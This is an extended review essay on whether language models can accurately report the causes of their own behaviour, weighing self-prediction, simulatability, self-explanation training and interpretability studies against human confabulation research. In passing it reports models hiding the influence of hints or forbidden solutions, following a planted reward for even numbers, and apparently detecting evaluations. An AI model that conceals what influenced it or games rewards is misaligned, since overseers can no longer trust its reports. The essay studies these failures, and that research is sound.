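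Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of questions, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples raised its accuracy to no more than about 35 percent. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4 percent accuracy, compared with 36.6 percent for Llama.

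The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further training in self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. Its predictions were therefore not based only on what it had learned about itself earlier.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in a study of grammar, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made only one sentence grammatical. They measured which sentence each model was more likely to write, then asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. If models can access their own probabilities, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better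 than they match a very similar model's.

A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than expected from that similarity. The comparison included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a string of random words with no correct continuation.

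This is a problem for Binder and colleagues' result, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model closely related to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result, but similarity still could.

However, the grammar study's questions were about English, not about the model. A model could decide which sentence is better from what it has learned about grammar, without trying to report which one it would be more likely to write. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. The two results are compatible if training can give models some ability to predict their own short answers that they don't show without training.

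Predicting an answer is also different from explaining it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the answer's second letter. A person asked what vegetable they would name can do the same by thinking "carrot", without knowing why carrots came to mind. Simulation would also explain why the models failed at questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

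The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on the task most like the experiments with planted hints. When the researchers trained models to predict whether Llama would give in to pressure and change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent of the time.

### Explanations that help an observer predict

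*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations by measuring whether they help an observer predict what a model will do. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guesses how the first model will answer a question about a similar patient, who differs in at most two features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

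The score is called normalized simulatability gain. It is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it adds 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.33. A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it makes predictions worse.

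The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of an original question and a counterfactual input. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11.0 and 36.5 percent.

This alone does not require privileged access, because any sensible explanation might help. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

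| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Some differences do not match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the paper concludes that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations produced between 88 and 95 percent of the same gain, so another capable model that sees only the question and the answer can supply most of what makes these explanations useful.

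The small remaining advantage may not come from introspection either. Some models could draw on their reasoning traces, though this can't explain the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't write them. A model's general beliefs may also shape both its answers and its explanations. A doctor who believes that age is the main risk factor will tend to diagnose by age and cite age as her reason, even if she has never observed herself making a diagnosis. A colleague with different beliefs would explain her diagnosis less well. Researchers could test this by taking the substitute explanations from a nearly identical model, much as Song and colleagues did with grammar.

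Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

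The gain averaged only 6.0 percent across models for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes. The GPT-5.2 example suggests one reason. People and models often answer a moral question with a principle that would justify their choice, whether or not it guided them. The other datasets give little support to the idea that models are hiding their biases. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in sex, race or age did not. The paper concludes that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

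Inconsistent answers account for some of the shortfall, since nobody can fully predict a model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent from the model's explanations.

### The smallest change that would flip an answer

If a model could reliably simulate its own answers, it could find out what caused one of them by imagining changes to the question. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this. In the paper's example, a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed that judgment, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk if the man's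 blood pressure had been 110. This reply is misleading if the model would still have predicted a high risk at 110, and not very informative if 130 would have been low enough to change the prediction.

To find the true smallest change, the researchers used simple tasks and collected each model's answer to every possible input. One task, which had 1,920 possible inputs, was to judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000.

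When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the seven models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, had to change the details of cheaper houses so that it would value them at more than $1.5 million. In 46 percent of cases, it chose the maximum for everything: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change only 2.9 percent of the time on average.

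Asking explicitly for the smallest change raised this to 14.9 percent, but most of the suggested changes were too small to flip the answer. On the income task, the share that flipped it fell from 97 to 36 percent.

o3 could always identify the closest of four options when asked, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found none in which the model explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if the question were about another model. Instructing it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

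Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about larger models. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit texts so that the models' own answers about them would change. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences that did or did not follow from each other. The share of edits that changed the model's answer was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling of model size. The edits stayed close to the original text, but the researchers did not know what the smallest effective edit would have been.

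Success with film reviews is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone can expect that replacing "terrible" with "great" will change almost any model's verdict. In another condition, the models had to name the reasons for their answer before editing the text. Their edits became smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits did not flip the answer more reliably, and Kalyvas and colleagues report that faithfulness fell overall.

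Both studies used models that are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Anyone who can rerun a model can test its suggestions, as Randl and colleagues did, instead of trusting them.

### The "Reality Check" objection

In *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (May 2026), Singh and colleagues question what a speaker's advantage over observers would show. They also argue that some studies used observers that were too weak, or no observers at all.

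In one such study, Ji-An and colleagues had shown a Llama model sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then asked it to label new sentences. It often succeeded, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that used only the numbers representing each word before the model had processed the words in context, and it did at least as well as Llama. In another version, they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

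Singh and colleagues' other objection is that a model may have an advantage simply because of its architecture. Several research groups have trained models to describe activations and found that a model describes its own better than another model can. Singh and colleagues reply that this is expected, because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model has to translate first. Similarly, most people can read their own handwriting more easily than a stranger can, but this doesn't give them insight into how they wrote it.

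Singh and colleagues direct this objection at studies that train models to describe activations, not at work on self-prediction or simulatability. They accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have had privileged access. But they require a model to represent its processing *as its own* for introspection in the strong sense, and a model can simulate its answer and read off a letter using only its usual processing, without representing it that way.

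A similar doubt applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because the same weights produce a model's answers and its explanations. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict the model's next answer than to someone who wants to know whether the model would mention an unusual influence, such as a professor's hint. A model could use the same beliefs about heart disease to make diagnoses and to explain them, but those beliefs wouldn't help it detect that a hint had changed a diagnosis.

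## Training models to report on their own processes

Most of the models described so far had no training in explaining themselves accurately. Researchers can train a model to do this by giving it preferences they have chosen, so that they know the right answers, and then fine-tuning it on correct reports. This is hard to do with people, who already have their own preferences. If a model's reports improve, it may have gained access to what drives its choices, or it may just have learned a better causal theory of itself. One way to tell these apart is to change the model's behavior afterwards. Its reports should change to match if they are based on access, but not if they come from a memorized theory.

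### Random preferences for 100 characters

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report preferences that fine-tuning had given them. It adapted a method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models to seek or avoid risk and found that they could describe this tendency. The new study used 100 imaginary choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

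The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights the models were using. These closely matched the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate sessions, they asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and making such a choice, but to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

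Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Finally, they tested the models on preferences they had not instilled, using 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had to infer what these characters would like.

| Correlation between stated weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
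|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest figures are close to those Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Those people had just watched themselves make 100 choices, whereas the models could not see any choices.

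There is less evidence about whether people can improve with training. Petitmengin and colleagues' guided interview helped students notice more swapped photographs, but only by helping them recall one choice. It did not teach them a skill they could use alone. Adam Morris, who worked on both studies of attribute weights, has written about the possibility of training people to introspect. Studies like those two could provide feedback for the training. Researchers could estimate someone's weights from their choices, tell them how far off their report was, and see whether they reported more accurately on another kind of choice.

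### What the design rules out

The models could not have guessed the instilled weights from common sense, because the weights were random. The original models' reports confirm this, since they barely correlated with the weights. The models also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because they made their choices and their reports in separate sessions.

But someone who had read 50 of Macbeth's decisions about condos could describe Macbeth's taste without introspecting. A model might likewise form a description of Macbeth during fine-tuning and repeat it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to use certain weights may also have disposed it to report them without introspection. Singh and colleagues note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens.

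The results for preferences the researchers had not instilled are harder to interpret, because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. A model that expects Jean Valjean to want a cheap cereal may choose the cheaper one and report that price matters, without observing its own choice. Training on reports improved accuracy here, but the models may have learned a general skill, such as expressing a mild dislike as a number. Researchers could test whether GPT-4o-mini's reports match GPT-4o's weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports do.

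### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine. They trained the models only on choices. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose correctly long before it could report its weights.

| Qwen3-32B | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and weights in use |
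|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but the same training did not make their reports accurate. Two models' reports ended up correlating negatively with their weights, which the researchers could not explain. So a model can learn a preference without learning to report it.

The difference seems to depend partly on where a model stores the preference. When the researchers removed, layer by layer, what Qwen3-32B had learned, the later, accurate version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model whose reports had been poor, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if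 the preference is available early enough for the layers that produce the words to use it.

They also tested whether choices and reports draw on the same learned information. For each of 32 new characters, they taught the character's preferences to both the earlier and the later version of Qwen3-32B. In each resulting model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

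To check these estimates, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that accurate reports can be based on the information that determines the choices. That information might still be something like a stored description of Macbeth. But if the description also determines which condo the model picks, then in reporting it the model is reporting a real cause, and the contrast between access and theory matters less.

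The method can't yet reliably assess an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights through a process unconnected to its choices. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later version of Qwen3-32B, so its longer training may explain some of the difference between the groups.

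### Describing features, interventions and hints

Models might also report things other than preferences. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about their own processing, using existing research methods to generate the correct answers.

The first kind of question was about what a feature inside the model responds to, such as the names of cities. The second was about what the model would write if researchers replaced one of its activations with one from another prompt. For example, the model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" if given an activation from a sentence about Rome. The third was about whether removing a hint would change the model's answer to an exam question, and what the new answer would be.

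Li and colleagues compared models trained to explain themselves with other models trained to explain them. The table shows how often the explanations were completely correct for the second and third kinds of question.

| Question | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replaced activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
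| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Qwen explained the effect of hints on Llama better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each model was still better at explaining itself than at explaining the other, and they attribute Llama's low score to a general weakness at the task. That may be right, but Qwen's explanations would still have been the better guide to whether a hint had swayed Llama.

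The results for replaced activations favor self-explanation, but the models' success depended little on reading the activation. When the researchers trained the models without showing them the replacement activation, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2 percent. Much of their accuracy must have come from the prompt and from what they had learned about their own likely answers.

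Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen did, and generally better than a Llama model nearly nine times its size. However, Llama 3 8B, a close relative, described them about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. The advantage seems to come from a shared internal format, much as Singh and colleagues argued about this kind of study. The larger Llama also improved when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format.

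Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. The copy was describing the model as it was before that training, so it was not strictly explaining itself either.

### Reports that follow changes in behavior

Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, so the explanations it learned from may no longer be true. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this effect to test whether a model learns a fixed theory of itself. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with and without a hint, then trained it to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They also trained it to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they drifted anyway.

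The model's explanations fit its current behavior better than its original behavior, even though the training explanations described only the original. When the two behaviors required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the current behavior 79 percent of the time. If the model had memorized the training explanations as a theory, its explanations should have fit the original behavior better.

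The researchers found the same effect in two other tasks. One concerned whether the model's verdict on people in stories from an online forum depended on the story being told in the first person. In that task, the current behavior won 82 percent of the time. The other concerned whether a user's stated role, such as fiction writer, affected the model's willingness to help, and there the current behavior won 63 percent of the time.

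The model could also explain behavior it hadn't been trained to explain. During the same training, Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions about fictitious subjects, without any explanations. It then correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5 percent of those questions. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted these effects no better than chance.

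The researchers also trained Qwen only on explanations of Llama's behavior, which were correct for Qwen on just 53 percent of the questions. Qwen still explained its own current behavior better than it explained Llama's, although its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 88 percent after training on explanations of its own behavior.

The effect reversed when the researchers stopped training the model to preserve its ordinary answers. In another experiment, they varied the share of training explanations that were true of the model at that moment. The effect appeared when at least 70 percent were true but vanished at 60 percent. Guo and colleagues think it is important that the explanations match the model in this way, though some of their tests with different training speeds did not fit that account.

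The researchers also altered activations at many points in the model. The alterations that changed its answers tended to change its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the requirement to preserve its answers, the correlation was 0.53. This suggests that the first model reused the processing that produced its answers when it explained them.

These results are strong evidence that the models were not relying on a memorized theory. They fit Binder and colleagues' suggestion that models simulate their own answers. Such simulation can reveal what influenced an answer without revealing the steps that produced it. The questions also named the influence, so the models did not have to identify it themselves. A shopper might correctly say whether she would have chosen differently had the stockings been in another order, yet never mention position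 when asked for her reasons. Guo and colleagues trained each model on only one task, so it is uncertain whether such training would help a model identify an unexpected influence on its own.

Li and colleagues suggest that researchers could also do the reverse and train a model's behavior to match its explanations. A model that claims to ignore users' suggestions, for example, would be trained to ignore them. This would make its claim accurate without teaching it anything about itself.

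### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to confess their shortcomings. Some confessions require little self-knowledge. If a user told a model not to use a certain command and it used the command anyway, the model can discover this by rereading its answer, as anyone could. Admitting that a professor's hint changed its answer is harder, because the answer may contain no sign of the hint.

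Training of this kind is therefore best suited to omissions that look like concealment. In Young's experiments, many models discussed a hint in their reasoning traces but left it out of their replies, so they had the information and needed only to disclose it. The training is less suited to confabulation, because a model can't disclose a cause it hasn't identified. Researchers would also have to check for false confessions, because models such as DeepSeek V4 readily blame themselves when a user says they were wrong.

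### Putting activations into words

Researchers often don't have correct explanations to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. An autoencoder is a system that learns to compress something and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which here is a passage of English.

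Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that uses two retrained copies of a model. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation from the original model and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, called the reconstructor, is given only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The paper explains that the researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. Instead, they count a description as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

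The score is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions capture:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The versions the researchers evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained them on summaries written by Claude and penalized the verbalizer for departing too far from that style. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words must have carried most of the information.

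In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer, and circuit tracing supported this account.

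The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, such as quotations that do not appear in it. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur across neighboring words, and being skeptical of specific details.

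### Identifying a state without explaining it

Reconstructions improved while the rate of false statements stayed steady, and this is central to an objection by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, they argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does.

They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case deleting the second would not lower the score. The score measures only how close the reconstruction comes to the original activation, so replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower it only if the new words led the reconstructor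 to a different activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted claims from descriptions to see how much each helped. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which seems to favor the method. But removing false claims related to the text also did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if claims help by pointing to roughly the right activation. All of these claims were about the text rather than what the model was doing with it, which a faithful explanation would have to get right.

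Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers did not rely on reconstruction alone. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

They also checked some descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, they asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of an activation and used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change they could apply to Claude's activations. After they applied it, Claude gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

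This goes beyond reconstruction, because it shows that the activation influenced Claude's choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and that the edit would work in either case.

Independent checks are hardest to find for the questions that matter most to safety researchers, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often during evaluations than during ordinary use, and tended to mention them less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks this difference. But that state might represent artificial wording or an exam format, and the verbalizer could still describe it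 as a suspicion.

They propose that researchers test a sample of the claims about what a state does by altering the state, and label the rest as hypotheses. Editing the descriptions makes such tests fairly easy to run, but a failed test can be hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, Claude's verse changed to match only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may have mattered more at another layer or been spread over several words. If so, the original description could have been true even when the edit had no effect.

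## Why people and models make up reasons

People and models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a model describes its behavior falsely because its training never discouraged this, penalizing false descriptions should help, but a penalty might only make the model describe less of its behavior if it can't use the information about what it did.

### Mindreading turned on oneself

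Psychologists use the term "mindreading" for working out what other people think and want from what they say and do. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own minds in the same way. According to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, which groups Carruthers with Nisbett and Wilson, the only notable difference in theories of this kind is that people have extra evidence about themselves, such as feelings, mental images and passing thoughts. On this view, confabulation is an ordinary error of interpretation. A shopper who wrongly says she chose her stockings for their sheerness has misinterpreted her own behavior, as a friend might have.

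The paper objects that people explain their own behavior differently from other people's. In one study by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained both sides' behavior. Observers then read the description and explained the same behavior. The people involved gave more reasons for what they did, while the observers more often cited causes other than reasons, such as a character trait.

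People are quicker to see that a flattering test score has biased someone else's opinion of the test than to see the same bias in themselves. Carruthers could reply that the extra evidence people have about themselves leads them astray, but an experiment by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler suggests that this doesn't explain the difference. They told some participants what the other person had been thinking, and it hardly changed how biased the participants thought that person was.

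This is suggestive at best, because a report of someone's thoughts is a poor substitute for having them, and the experiment was about noticing bias, not inventing reasons. According to the paper, nobody has directly tested whether people make up reasons more readily for themselves than for others. Morris and colleagues' finding that choosers did better than observers doesn't settle this question either, because the choosers could have been interpreting thoughts and feelings that the observers never saw.

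### Rationalization as a useful fiction

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that made-up reasons can be useful. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which involve no reasoning but often lead to sensible behavior. In Fiji, for example, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafood because it is taboo, and most of it is toxic. A woman who concludes that she avoids it because it is dangerous is wrong about her reason. But her new belief that the seafood is dangerous is true, and she can use it to decide not to feed the seafood to a sick relative.

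This works only if people make up sensible reasons. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Either belief would account for the recoil, but only the first fits what she knows about animals. Cushman argues that rationalization roughly follows Bayes' rule, which combines how well a belief would explain the action with how likely the belief was to begin with.

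People must also adopt the reasons they make up. Cushman cites an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into believing that they had subliminally picked one of two vacation destinations. Those who thought they had picked Greece over Thailand, for instance, came to like Greece more. A real choice might only reveal an existing preference, so the trick makes this better evidence that the preference changed. But Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, calculates that the largest shift in the study was only about 0.07 points on a 6-point scale, or roughly 1 percent.

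*Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, 2020) raises a more basic problem. Suppose a woman walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly on instinct, and decides that she must be afraid of the river. The next day she has both the instinct and the fear, so her aversion is stronger than the fear alone can explain, and she concludes that she is more afraid than she thought. If this kept happening, she would eventually be terrified. But her fear might stop growing early, since a mild fear is enough to explain why she took the road.

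Stanford and colleagues' evidence that rationalization can make beliefs less accurate is harder to answer. In their research, people judged a child left alone to be in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. They suggest that the main benefit of rationalization is social, because it makes people's motives more coherent, so others can predict what they will do and are more willing to cooperate with them.

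### The felt duty to have a reason

*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* proposes that people make up reasons because they feel obliged to know why they hold their attitudes. Suppose someone prefers a branded yogurt to a supermarket one because advertising made the brand look sophisticated. Listeners expect to hear about the flavor, so if he gave his real reason, they would think something was wrong with his preference.

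The theory explains why people offer reasons even for views they don't hold. In a survey the paper describes, researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to moral questions, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of two reversals. Two people who had agreed that harming innocents can be permissible then argued that innocents should never be hurt.

It also fits studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which people made up reasons even when the researchers told them nobody would read what they wrote. The paper cites this as evidence against the simpler idea that people make up reasons to avoid embarrassment. But people could have picked up the habit in conversation and continued it in private.

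The theory's weak point is the desire to meet the obligation, which the paper says could be as minimal as a tendency. But a tendency to give reasons when asked is what the theory was supposed to explain, so researchers would need to measure the sense of obligation separately to avoid circular reasoning. The paper says the obligation doesn't apply to cravings, so the theory predicts that people will make up fewer reasons for wanting a slice of cake than for preferring one job candidate to another.

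These theories are compatible. A shopper could feel obliged to give a reason, find one by interpreting her own choice as she would a stranger's, and then start to care about sheerness.

### How training could produce false self-descriptions

Explanations of the same failure in models usually start with training. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but learned to do it on its own. A sentence such as "36 + 59 = 95" gives the answer but not a method that a network could use to find it. If this is the main cause, models should misdescribe their methods even before fine-tuning, and should give the same descriptions even when their methods differ.

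Fine-tuning could make the problem worse. Developers often train a model to get higher scores from a reward model, a second model that scores replies roughly as human raters would. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this rewards plausibility, because raters favor replies that seem coherent to them.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the effect of reward models on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it algebra problems with a "math book" containing solutions and told it not to use the solutions. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when the book had the right solution than when it had an unrelated one, but the share of replies that admitted using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

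The researchers then generated 16 replies to each problem and had a reward model pick the best. When the solution was available, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent, or from about seven to about four of the 254 problems. Accuracy also rose when the solution was missing, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so these changes may not mean that the model was learning to cheat quietly.

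Their other task gives better evidence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes. Picking the best-scoring replies raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, and the effect of mentioning the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

A reward model scores only text, so it can't penalize a false account that reads well. When Ferreira and colleagues also gave it evidence of whether removing the forbidden cue changed the answer, misleading explanations became less common. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded models directly for disclosing what had influenced them, either random words inserted into the prompt or a user's opinion. The models improved, but training on one kind of influence carried over only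 weakly to the other. The lack of a penalty therefore seems to be part of the problem. If it were the whole problem, models that had learned to disclose one influence should have disclosed the other about as readily.

Most of these experiments used cues that the model had been told to ignore, so they reveal more about concealment than about confabulation. They don't show that fine-tuning made Claude say it had carried the 1. Researchers could test this by checking whether reward models score the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 higher than an accurate one.

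People face similar incentives. Cushman describes the psychologist Daryl Bem's view that other people strongly reinforce explanations that mention beliefs and desires. Like a reward model, a listener can usually judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

### How much of the parallel holds

People and models both leave out real causes, but often for different reasons. The split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere had probably never received the snow scene, whereas many models discussed a hint in their reasoning traces and then left it out of their replies. Both also give a plausible account in place of the real cause, though fluent models can easily produce one. Barez and colleagues, who compare models with split-brain patients, call the analogy speculative.

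It is less clear that models' false accounts come from a general theory. Claude's description of carrying the 1 fits well, but models' guesses about injected concepts do not. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that when researchers injected concepts at certain layers and strengths, more than 85 percent of Qwen 235B's wrong guesses were "apple". No theory of what researchers tend to inject would favor apples so heavily, so the model seems to have fallen back on a default answer. Llama 405B did this much less, and "apple" rarely made up more than 40 percent of its wrong guesses. Guo and colleagues' trained models don't fit either, because their explanations followed changes in their own behavior.

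People who confabulate also fail to notice that their account is wrong. A model could do the same in the full sense only if it believed its account.

### Can a model be sincerely wrong?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can legitimately describe a system as having beliefs when doing so helps predict what it does. On this view, researchers can test whether a model believes its own explanation. If a model says it chose a nurse for her skills, it should also predict that it would still choose her if she were a man, however researchers phrase the question. If its answers are inconsistent, it may have no belief about why it chose her, rather than a mistaken one.

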